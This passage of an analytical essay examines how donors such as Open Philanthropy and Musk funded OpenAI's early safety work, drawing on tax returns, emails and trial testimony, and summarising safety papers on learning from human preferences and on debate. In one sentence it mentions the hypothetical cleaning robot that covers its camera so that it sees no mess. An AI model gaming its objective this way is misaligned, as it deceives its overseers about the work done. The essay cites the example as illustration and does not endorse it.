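These ties affect how far the decision can be trusted. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again before recommending the grant. At least two of these advisers worked for OpenAI. People who choose to join a laboratory tend to think highly of it, so even honest advice may have favoured OpenAI.

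Karnofsky told the June audience that he and Tuna gave final approval to grants. Open Philanthropy did not report that he stepped aside from this one. If he didn't, he helped approve a grant that gave him a board seat and supported his future brother-in-law's employer.

In Open Philanthropy's defence, it disclosed all this on the page that announced the grant. Nobody could own shares in OpenAI at the time, so the grant could pay its researchers' salaries but not make them rich. Karnofsky said that his team had discussed the arguments for and against the grant at length with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute was by then called. Both institutes depended on donors and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. Karnofsky added that consulting them did not guarantee that the decision was right.

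Open Philanthropy deliberately relied on personal knowledge. Karnofsky said in December that the main case for a grant was often the staff's opinion of the people involved. Few donors can have known a grantee's researchers better than he did, but he lived with some of them, which makes it hard to stay impartial.

The ties also make it harder to say whether the funder influenced the laboratory or the laboratory's researchers influenced the funder. Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI before the grant and may even have been the reason Open Philanthropy took an interest. If so, safety researchers attracted the funder, which is close to the reverse of the funder explanation.

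One of OpenAI's best-known early safety results supports this order of events. At the May event, Karnofsky described the forthcoming paper on it as an example of the research he wanted to see, and said Open Philanthropy had not funded the work. The researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to express as a score, by having a person repeatedly pick the better of two short clips. DeepMind's safety team later built on this idea.

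In June, Karnofsky said that the paper had come out of OpenAI and that its main authors were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The work must have been well under way by March. The team had started before Open Philanthropy's money arrived and was still growing when it did.

### The price of an endorsement

The blogger Ben Hoffman was an early critic of the grant. The $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI's founders had announced, so some people thought Open Philanthropy had got its board seat cheaply. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price was the problem. If $30 million meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support.

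Hoffman worried less about people who already followed the subject than about someone arriving a year later and wondering which AI safety organisations to support. That person would find OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list, with a grant that was, by Hoffman's count, larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined, and would take this as approval. If the other organisations on the list kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, the newcomer would think everyone agreed.

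In the comments, one reader doubted that OpenAI needed anybody's approval, since it had famous founders and was hiring all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that donors had only pledged the $1 billion, so $30 million could be a large share of the money OpenAI actually had. That reader was right, since donors gave OpenAI about $133 million in total between 2016 and 2020.

Hoffman replied that a large sum would be no better. He thought OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, so a donation big enough to help it grow would do harm, while one too small to matter would mostly be an endorsement. Judging by the figures, the grant was probably big enough to help OpenAI grow, but a donation that pays for a lot of research can also show others that the donor approves.

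Like him, Open Philanthropy assumed that a large grant could signal endorsement. It had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016, partly because it felt that a larger grant might signal a stronger endorsement than MIRI had earned. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains why Open Philanthropy then renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less about the signal any one of them would send. By its 2016 reasoning, its 2017 grant to OpenAI, sixty times the size of MIRI's 2016 grant, surely looked like an endorsement.

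The sizes of the two grants are an imperfect measure of which organisation Open Philanthropy preferred, because MIRI's budget was small. The new MIRI grant was $1.25 million a year, an eighth of what OpenAI received. Open Philanthropy meant it to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies that MIRI spent around $2.5 million a year. A grant of $10 million a year would have been about four times that. Still, even after the favourable review, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research and justified the grant by a "nontrivial chance" that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable.

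In a companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI drew money and attention away from organisations such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on how to make a superintelligent machine share human values. Open Philanthropy's own giving does not fit this claim very well, since it increased its support for MIRI seven months after announcing the OpenAI grant, though other donors may have behaved differently.

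Hoffman also told a commenter that he would be very pleasantly surprised to learn that OpenAI had a good $30 million safety programme that was hard to fund because of internal politics, though he added that Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant would then have been a gross misrepresentation. OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, which is at least slight evidence for such a programme. But Open Philanthropy chose to offer something else, and the terms of the grant did not guarantee a safety programme of any size.

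### Did the grant speed up AI?

At the June 2017 event, an audience member raised a more serious worry, that OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome because its work looked more like an attempt at general AI than Google's narrower applications did. Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing" and admitted to some concern. He said the grant was meant less to speed up OpenAI in its current form than to influence what it became.

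He also rejected the idea of a race between research that makes AI more powerful and research that makes it safe. He argued that safety problems would become easier to study as researchers got closer to powerful AI, because they would have something like the real system to work with. Ten years of pure safety research before any progress on the technology might therefore achieve little. He thought most of the value of early work lay in building a community of people used to thinking about the problem.

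This is a reasonable argument against spending everything on early safety research, but it does not show that faster progress is harmless. If safety problems become easy to study in 2030 and the systems become dangerous in 2035, researchers have five useful years. If funding moves both dates forward by a year, they lose nothing on Karnofsky's argument, but if it moves only the second date, they have four years. Karnofsky later partly conceded this point, telling Patel that, all else being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad.

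The grant was large enough to matter to OpenAI's research. One year's funding would have covered most of the $12 million of chips that Sutskever asked for in July 2017.

Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have continued without it, since the laboratory had been running for more than a year and had other donors. They think it would most likely have turned to investors sooner, though its first donors might have given more instead. They conclude that the grant had little effect on the speed of AI progress, and may even have slowed it slightly by delaying OpenAI's search for commercial money.

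Without the grant, OpenAI could quite plausibly have turned to investors, because its leaders were already planning a for-profit company by the summer of 2017. It is hard to believe that other donors would have replaced the money, since the original donors left most of their announced $1 billion unpaid and Musk stopped his quarterly gifts that year. Research of this kind also depends partly on luck, so a laboratory that can afford fewer large experiments is less likely to produce an impressive result. OpenAI might therefore have approached Microsoft with weaker results and received worse terms. The possibility of other funding is a good argument against the claim that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but it does less to show that the grant made no difference between 2017 and 2019.

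If OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, it would probably have paid its safety researchers anyway, so Open Philanthropy cannot take much credit for their salaries. Tallinn's argument about DeepMind has a similarly awkward consequence. Open Philanthropy's best remaining claim to have made OpenAI safer rests on what Karnofsky did with the board seat.

### One vote among several

The membership of OpenAI's board is fairly well documented, though nobody has published the board's minutes. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership from the nonprofit's tax filings and archived web pages.

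| Date | Directors | Serving with Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | Altman, Brockman, Chris Clark, Musk, Sutskever |
| 20 February 2018 | 4 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever |
| March 2019 | 8 | Altman, Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Hoffman, Tasha McCauley, Sutskever, Zilis |

Clark was OpenAI's first chief operating officer, D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, and the Hoffman in the last row is Reid Hoffman, not the blogger. Loeber found that OpenAI's website and its 2019 tax filing listed Sue Yoon as a director instead of Zilis, but the company's March 2019 announcement named Zilis.

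Karnofsky's formal power was greatest just after Musk left, when he held one of the board's four votes. By March 2019 he held one of eight. Until Reid Hoffman joined in the March after Musk's departure, Karnofsky was the only director who was not a founder of OpenAI. He could question the other three about safety more or less on his own, but they could outvote him whenever they agreed.

Karnofsky told the December 2017 audience that Open Philanthropy tried not to control the organisations it funded. By default, it trusted a grantee's knowledge of its own work, and its staff were supposed to ask themselves whether interfering did more harm than good. He was speaking about grants in general, and a director has duties that an ordinary funder does not, but his remarks suggest that he would have seen his role at OpenAI as mostly persuasion.

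OpenAI had come round to Open Philanthropy's view on openness before Open Philanthropy took its board seat. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. The few sources it listed included "Should AI Be Open?", a critical essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk had received the same essay in January 2016, and it had prompted Sutskever to say that OpenAI should become less open. Because the founders had already discussed the change more than a year earlier, the board seat cannot explain it.

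There are second-hand reports of improvements at OpenAI that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from describing. These reports may be true, since directors often do their useful work in private conversations. But outsiders can't check them, so they add almost nothing to the case for the grant.

### The September 2017 email

The best evidence of Karnofsky using his position is an email of 22 September 2017, in which Zilis relayed to Musk what Altman had just told her. Two days earlier, Musk had given his co-founders an ultimatum and suspended his funding.

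According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman said that the move to a for-profit had "irked" Karnofsky. Karnofsky had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, more than three times the first grant and well over twice what Musk gave in total.

The story reached Musk third-hand, and the figure came from Altman, who had a reason to make the nonprofit look affordable because he had just told Musk he was still enthusiastic about it. But Altman was more cautious about fundraising than Brockman and Sutskever. In the same conversation, he said he could see a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, while they believed in hundreds of millions. Karnofsky's annoyance is the most reliable part of the account, since Altman had little reason to invent it.

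Like Musk's ultimatum, this possible offer concerned OpenAI's legal form rather than safety research, but Karnofsky probably saw the legal form as a safety question. In June he had said that part of OpenAI's appeal was that its founders were willing to put aside opportunities for profit. A company that owed its investors a return might find it harder to slow down or to withhold a dangerous system.

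His objection probably did not decide anything. According to the email, almost everyone at OpenAI had also heard in the previous day that the for-profit structure was not happening. The dispute with Musk is enough to explain why it was dropped. The $100 million also does not seem to have arrived. Subtracting Musk's $38 million and the original $30 million from OpenAI's reported donations up to 2020 leaves only about $65 million for all other gifts.

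The negotiations also show a weakness in the board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant. OpenAI says that in the summer of 2017, only a few months after the grant, the founders and Musk agreed that the next step should be a for-profit. In July Brockman outlined a plan in which the nonprofit would do AI research until the end of that year and a for-profit would take over in 2018. In September Musk proposed a board for the new company with no seat reserved for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is not among the visible recipients of the published messages about the plan, though some names are blacked out.

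Karnofsky's seat was on the nonprofit's board, so it would have lost much of its value if OpenAI's research had moved to a company that the nonprofit did not control. The capped-profit company of March 2019 avoided this by leaving the nonprofit in charge. That outcome is consistent with Karnofsky having pressed his case successfully, but Brockman and others had also argued for keeping the nonprofit. No record shows how Karnofsky voted on the new company, or whether he still objected.

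### Leaving the board

Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021, more than four years after he joined and after the three-year grant had ended. Loeber reports that Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother. OpenAI made no announcement at the time, and his name disappeared from its website's list of directors between October and November.

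Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on 8 September. Loeber thought Karnofsky had chosen her to take over what seemed to be a permanent seat. A reader replied that the arrangement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky might have recommended Toner but could not have insisted on her. The reader is probably right, since Karnofsky later described the seat as lasting "for a few years". Toner was one of the four remaining directors when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but Open Philanthropy's formal claim to a seat had probably expired long before then.

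### The answers Open Philanthropy never published

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy said it would later judge it by asking whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and whether the two organizations still agreed on the main issues of AI risk. It planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one at the end of the three-year grant, when it would consider whether to renew.

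Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews or renewed the grant. Karnofsky told the December 2017 audience that it had only just begun to review its past grants, and that it would often keep the results private because publishing too much could damage its relations with the organisations it funded. Staff who proposed a grant were supposed to predict its results and attach probabilities. Open Philanthropy published some of those predictions for other grants, but its page on OpenAI has none.

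Outsiders can easily answer the second question, since OpenAI was plainly still a leading group. The third is harder. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's closest contacts there, had left with his sister by 2021 to start a competitor. That is a bad sign for the partnership, but it does not show what Open Philanthropy itself thought. The first question was the most important, and it cannot be answered from the public evidence.

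In the 2023 interview with Patel, Karnofsky said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He thought it had hyped AI and hastened its progress, but had also set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He defended the grant separately, on the grounds that much of its purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

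His overall verdict is unclear in the printed transcript, where he says that he doesn't look back on the grant as one of the better ones, "not one of the worse ones". The contrast makes sense only if the "don't" is a mistake and he meant that the grant was one of the better ones, which would also fit the rest of his answer. He gave no example of a decision that changed because he was on the board.

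Holden Karnofsky is the best-informed witness, but he has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, who once worked at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he joined Anthropic himself in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more powerful models.

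## How much of the donors' money reached safety work at OpenAI

Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million from 2016 to 2019, and its safety team probably cost a few million dollars a year. Musk and Open Philanthropy each gave enough to cover that cost on their own, but neither required OpenAI to spend the money on safety. OpenAI pooled their gifts with everyone else's and spent most of the money on computing, other staff and premises.

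### Income and spending

OpenAI was a tax-exempt charity, so it had to file a Form 990, the public return that US nonprofits submit each year. The table's figures come from those returns, as collected in ProPublica's database entry *Openai Inc*. The salaries exclude benefits and payroll taxes.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Salaries | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | $11.2m | $6.7m | $2.6m |
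| 2017 | $33.2m | $28.7m | $14.6m | $7.1m |
| 2018 | $49.9m | $51.5m | $13.2m | $2.2m |
| 2019 | $33.6m | $3.3m | Not comparable | $30.8m |

The donations in the table total $130.5 million. Another $2.7 million in 2020 brings that to the $133.2 million OpenAI's lawyers cited in court. OpenAI had almost no other income until 2019. Other AI nonprofits had richer patrons. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $125 million in February 2018 to an AI institute he had founded, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018).

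In 2018 OpenAI's spending rose by 80 percent while its salary bill fell by about a tenth, partly because a few very large early pay packages had ended. Sutskever received $1.9 million in 2016, about a sixth of OpenAI's spending that year, and $175,000 in 2018.

Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a breakdown of the 2018 return, lists $2.3 million for premises and smaller sums for lawyers, travel and conferences. About $31 million of that year's spending is not itemised. Computing is the most likely explanation, since Sutskever had been asking for many more chips. If so, the extra money donors gave in 2018 mostly paid for computing.

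The 2019 figures look odd because most staff moved to the new capped-profit company, which took over most of the payroll. The nonprofit kept collecting donations but spent only a tenth of them. At the end of the year it still had $30.8 million, nearly a quarter of what donors had given since 2016. That money funded little safety research before 2020, unless the nonprofit lent it to the company.

### The other donors

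A charity does not have to name its donors in the public copy of its tax return, so the names of OpenAI's donors come from its announcements, the donors' own filings and the 2026 trial. An early page on OpenAI's website listed Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator, as individual sponsors. If Musk's complaint to Brockman in November 2017 was accurate, being listed did not mean that someone had paid. Altman told the jury that he had given $3.75 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

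When OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure from the board in February 2018, it also welcomed new donors, including Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, Michael Seibel of Y Combinator, and Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve. It said Hoffman was "significantly increasing" his contribution.

More detail about that year came out at the trial. OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million and raised just under half of it, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, a running log of the case. The major donors were Newell, Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Good Ventures, Amazon Web Services, Fidelity Charitable and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. Fidelity Charitable runs donor-advised funds, so we can't tell from its name whose money it was. *Gabe Newell Donated $20 Million to OpenAI in 2018* (Taran, 2026) reported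 that Newell was "enthusiastic" about OpenAI's potential and was the only member of its informal advisory board.

Altman is one of the few of these people who left a record of why they gave, including in his emails to Musk. According to Timelines Wiki, he also voiced concern about advanced AI in June 2015 and said he had recently invested in a company doing safety research.

| Donor | Amount | Reason on record |
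|---|---|---|
| Musk | About $38m | Fear of advanced AI, and of DeepMind building it first |
| Open Philanthropy | Up to $30m | Reducing AI risk |
| Newell | $20m | Enthusiasm for OpenAI's potential |
| Altman | $3.75m | Concern about advanced AI, and a wish for someone other than Google to build it |
| Tallinn | Disputed, possibly nothing | Reducing AI risk |
| Hoffman, Amazon Web Services, Alameda Research | Unknown | None in OpenAI's announcements |

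The first four rows come to about $92 million, which leaves some $41 million from everyone else.

The donor of one large gift is hard to identify. In a note to its 2018 return, *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, OpenAI reported that someone had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The amount and year of payment match Newell's gift, but they could also match the last two years of Open Philanthropy's grant, if those were paid early.

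Open Philanthropy's $30 million is best treated as an upper limit. To show that it had broad public support, OpenAI had to add up how much each of its largest private donors had given above a threshold of 2 percent of its total income, or about $2.7 million. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists a total excess of $41.0 million over five years. That total leaves out money that came through other public charities, as most of Musk's did. If the full $30 million from Open Philanthropy and $20 million from Newell had counted, those two donors alone would have exceeded the threshold by a combined $44.7 million. So some of that money must have come through another charity, arrived after 2020 or never arrived.

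### Musk's share

Based on OpenAI's tax returns, Musk gave 28.5 percent of its donations and Open Philanthropy 22.5 percent, or 51 percent together. OpenAI's 2024 statement allows a less exact estimate. It put income from donors other than Musk at more than $90 million, so Musk's $38 million was at most about 30 percent of the total and Open Philanthropy's $30 million at most about 23 percent. Altman also told the jury that Musk had supplied 28 percent, according to California Insider's *Closing Arguments in High-Stakes OpenAI Trial Focus on Reputation, Character*.

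Safety-motivated funders supplied about half of OpenAI's donations if Musk counts as one, and about a quarter if he doesn't.

Musk has claimed much more. In an October 2022 message to Altman, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding". Altman told Zilis that he did not know what Musk meant by A and B rounds. These are rounds of investment in a company, and OpenAI was a charity when Musk was giving. The American Bazaar reported that in a January 2026 court filing, Musk put his $38 million at about 60 percent of OpenAI's early seed funding.

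The 60 percent figure is roughly right for 2016 and 2017, when donors gave a total of $47.0 million. Musk's quarterly gifts came to about $25 million, or 53 percent, and the rent he paid, just under $3 million, brings his share close to 60 percent. But the $38 million includes rent he paid until September 2020, and by then OpenAI had received far more from others. The claim compares nearly five years of his giving with the laboratory's income from a much shorter period.

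In 2016 Musk's share was higher still. The Musk Foundation gave $10 million to YC.org that year, and YC.org gave $10 million to OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*, which summarised a TechCrunch investigation of tax filings. That was 73 percent of OpenAI's donations for the year. Amodei joined the laboratory in 2016, so the case that Musk paid for the start of its safety work is much stronger than his overall share suggests.

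Musk's lawyers also presented a larger figure, for what he could recover from the lawsuit. His expert witness, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, credited him with 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value and estimated that he could recover up to $109.43 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026). Musk argued that his involvement had given the laboratory instant credibility. That may well be true, but the estimate has no bearing on who funded the safety team.

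### The safety team

Amodei led OpenAI's safety work at first, before Christiano began leading its alignment research. By 2018 Amodei was OpenAI's research director. According to people who spoke to Semafor, he had also become a key figure in its direction, pushing forward the large language models that eventually led to ChatGPT.

The safety team's size is much less certain, because neither the returns nor OpenAI's announcements divide the staff by team. The laboratory had about 40 people at the start of 2017 and 55 that July. The 2018 return lists 113 employees, including anyone who worked there for only part of the year. In March 2019 about 100 people worked in capabilities, safety and policy combined. Ten safety researchers in 2018 is a reasonable guess, and 30 would be surprising.

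OpenAI's leaders said little about safety when they asked for money. Sutskever's June 2017 update for Musk covered computing, video games and robots at length but didn't mention safety research, although OpenAI's best-known safety paper of the period came out that same week. In July he listed what the laboratory needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results every year, many more chips, more staff and an advantage in hardware. In January 2018 Brockman described safety as one part of a single software team, alongside algorithms and public demonstrations.

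The team still had some influence over how OpenAI raised money. Altman consulted some of its members about the digital currency plan of January 2018 a day before he intended to consult the rest of the staff. OpenAI seems to have thought of the currency partly as a way for buyers to pay for computing in advance. The researchers objected to the plan, although the money might have paid their salaries.

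An OpenAI employee testified at the trial that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### What the team produced

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is often associated with OpenAI because Amodei and Christiano, two of its authors, went to work there soon afterward. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover its own camera so that it sees no mess.

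"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, when John Schulman was the only one of its six authors at OpenAI, which paid him $275,000 that year. Amodei was still at Google. OpenAI's donors therefore paid for very little of OpenAI's most cited early safety agenda, although they soon funded the people who went on to work on it.

The donors have a stronger claim to credit for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. DeepMind's 2018 plan reused its method of training one program on another's predictions of what people will prefer. In the 2017 experiments, people compared clips one or two seconds long. The predicting program, called the reward predictor, learned to give points to each moment of a clip so that the clips people preferred got higher totals.

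If the reward predictor gives clip A a total of *a* points and clip B a total of *b*, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). With 2 points for A and 1 for B, the probability is about 73 percent. If the person chooses B, training lowers the predictor's estimate for A and raises its estimate for B. To save time, the researchers mostly showed people pairs for which several copies of the predictor gave differing predictions.

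The backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of one person's time. On a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 choices were enough for the program to do nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices, the program learned to play most of the games it tried, but it usually did worse than one trained on the score. In all of these experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the program did.

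This research was cheap by OpenAI's standards, since the Dota 2 program was using thousands of processor cores at the time. OpenAI's donors paid for only part of it, because Leike, Legg and another author worked at DeepMind and Google paid their salaries.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei considered tasks that are too hard for a person to judge from a short clip. They proposed having two programs argue for different answers while a person decides which made the better case. They reasoned that it is easier to expose a lie than to find the truth unaided. They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when it saw only six random pixels, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debating programs chose the six pixels. The test shows that a weak judge can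 learn something from a contest between stronger players, though it is very far from an argument between superhuman machines.

In September 2019 OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler and colleagues, which applied to text the method that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from human feedback. The language model needed 5,000 human comparisons of its outputs to learn to continue a passage in a given style and 60,000 to learn to summarise, and its summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the original. By then the capped-profit company was paying most of OpenAI's staff, so its investors may have funded much of this work.

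### What the team cost

In 2016 OpenAI was offering new recruits $300,000 a year, including the target bonus. At that rate, ten safety researchers would have cost $3 million a year in pay, plus the cost of offices, computers and administrators. In 2018 OpenAI's total spending was about $456,000 per employee. The table applies both rates to teams of different sizes.

| Team size | Pay only, at $300,000 each | Full share of all costs, at $456,000 each |
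|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.5m | $2.3m |
| 10 | $3.0m | $4.6m |
| 20 | $6.0m | $9.1m |
| 33 | $9.9m | $15.0m |

The higher rate is probably too high for safety researchers because it includes an equal share of the computing bill for each of them, and much of their work needed little computing. Even $300,000 may be too high an average. Amodei received about $400,000 in 2018 including benefits, but he was one of the best-paid employees. Pay and benefits for all 113 employees averaged only $136,000, though that includes people who stayed for part of the year.

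Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have paid 33 researchers at $300,000 each, equal to a third of OpenAI's staff in early 2019. The safety team was almost certainly smaller than that, so Open Philanthropy almost certainly gave more than the team's total pay. Ten safety researchers at the same rate would have cost $6 million over 2017 and 2018, or 7.5 percent of the $80.2 million OpenAI spent in those two years.

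Any such estimate must be rough. In 2018, for example, Amodei was a leading safety researcher but also directed research that made OpenAI's models more capable. An accountant could reasonably count his $384,167 salary as spending on safety or on capabilities, or split it between the two.

### Why general support is hard to trace

Open Philanthropy's grant was general support, and so was the $16.0 million that YC.org passed to OpenAI in 2017, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*. This money goes into a common account, so no dollar can be traced to a particular researcher. There are still two sensible ways to divide the credit, and they can give very different answers.

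The simpler method is to assume that OpenAI split every donor's money in the same proportions. If it spent $3 million of its $51.5 million on safety in 2018, about 6 percent of each donor's money went there. Open Philanthropy's $10 million for that year would then have paid for $580,000 of safety work, or about two researchers. At 6 to 10 percent, between $2 million and $4 million of Musk's $38 million would have gone to safety.

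The other way is to ask what OpenAI would have cut without a particular gift. This is closer to what a donor wants to know, but the answer depends on the year. When OpenAI had plenty of money, a smaller budget would probably have meant fewer chips. Most of the growth in spending in 2018 went on things other than pay, so an extra $10 million that year may have bought a good deal of computing power without adding to the safety team. A donor who feared that AI was advancing too quickly would not have wanted that.

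The share of a gift that reached safety work could have been quite different at the end of 2017, when OpenAI was short of money. It had $6.8 million in cash, less than three months' spending at that year's rate, and owed $3.0 million to its officers or directors. Altman testified that it had "an extremely short runway" after Musk suspended his gifts. A laboratory in that position may have to let people go, and a large gift could have kept all of them employed, including the safety researchers. Hoffman covered salaries during this period and may have done more for the safety team in a few months than some donors did in years, though there is no record that he gave for safety reasons.

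### Money earmarked for safety

An earmarked grant would be easier to trace, but none of OpenAI's large donors is known to have made one. OpenAI's 2018 return, as Siviq presents it, shows only unrestricted net assets at the start and end of that year. A charity has to report earmarked money separately until it spends it, so OpenAI held none on either date. It could still have received a smaller earmarked gift and spent it within the year.

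The trial testimony also suggests this. OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on Musk's gifts. None did, including his financial adviser and his chief of staff, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quoted.

In January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI opened, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute specifically for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals and that summer awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Most of the recipients were university researchers. Anyone can match each grant to a person and a project, which is impossible with the $38 million that Musk later gave OpenAI.

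Earmarks also do more good when the recipient was not already planning to do the work. A computer scientist with no other funding for safety research probably needed the grant to do it. OpenAI was already paying safety researchers, so an earmarked gift might only have freed its own money for chips. Still, $10 million would have paid ten researchers for more than three years, and a donor who required yearly reports on them would at least have known how many there were.

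OpenAI's first request to Open Philanthropy was for money earmarked for safety research. Tallinn, who met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI, also offered to fund such research. Semafor reported that he gave nothing in the end, but OpenAI welcomed him as a new donor in its February 2018 announcement.

Tallinn may have promised money and then not paid it, or he may have made a small gift that he or the reporter later overlooked. The first seems slightly more likely, because Semafor had interviewed him and a welcome on a website doesn't prove that he paid. If he did pay, the gift was probably modest, because he is not among the major 2018 donors disclosed at the trial.

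## Whether the funders brought the concern about AI risk or found it there

Funding could have affected how seriously a laboratory took AI risk even if nobody can trace the money to a particular researcher. Funders such as Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy may have brought the concern with them, so that the laboratories did safety work because their funders cared about it. Or the founders and early researchers may already have cared and looked for funders who agreed. The second explanation fits DeepMind better, because Legg was warning about superhuman machines before the company existed. The two are harder to separate at OpenAI, since Musk and Altman were donors as well as founders.

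Both readings predict that a laboratory with worried funders will have a safety team, so finding one doesn't help us choose between them. They predict different answers to the questions below.

| Question | If the funders brought the concern | If the founders already had it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the founders first express it? | After they met the funders | Before |
| What happened to safety work when the funders left? | It shrank or stopped | It continued |
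| Who asked for safety conditions in a deal? | The funders | The founders |
| Did other laboratories with the same funders have safety teams? | Yes | Only if their founders cared too |

A founder who needs money may exaggerate a worry that a potential funder shares. Statements from before the fundraising began are therefore the most useful evidence of what the founder already believed.

### Legg before DeepMind

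Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to do as well as any general agent can in an unknown environment. AIXI can't be built because it assumes unlimited computing power, but researchers can use it to prove results about extremely capable machines. Legg also asked what such machines would mean for the world and whether the subject deserved more study.

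In 2009 he wrote about how to fund safe AGI. His impression was that Yudkowsky's institute trusted only a single, centrally coordinated project whose design someone could prove safe, and he thought that backing only one project would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. When one team started to make serious progress, the organisation would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

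DeepMind seems to have had no safety researchers in its first years, and Tallinn remarked that the company added them later. The delay could suggest that the founders had to learn to care about AI risk. But Legg had proposed leaving most of the safety work until later, so we would also expect the delay from a founder who was already concerned.

Legg described the danger of AGI in public in October 2009, in a talk to about 50 people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reports his final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common, researchers would have strong algorithms for deep neural networks, and scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building AGI modelled on the brain, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers. He expected there would still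 be no practical theory of how to make such AGI safe.

Legg gave that talk about a year before DeepMind took its name, and before Thiel had invested. He had some connection to the donors' world, having won a $10,000 prize that carried the name of Yudkowsky's institute. But a small prize for academic work is a poor explanation for a worry he had reached through his own research.

By the end of 2011 Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. DeepMind had investors by then, so these answers are weaker evidence than the 2009 talk that his concern predated their involvement. He also thought the problem needed much more money, but that extra money alone was unlikely to help much and might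 make things worse, because the main obstacle was cultural. Few researchers took seriously the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes.

There is much less evidence about the other two founders before 2010. According to Mallaby, as quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its assumption that a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI. Legg's record is evidence that he was worried before the investors came, but not that the other two founders were.

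### Altman before OpenAI

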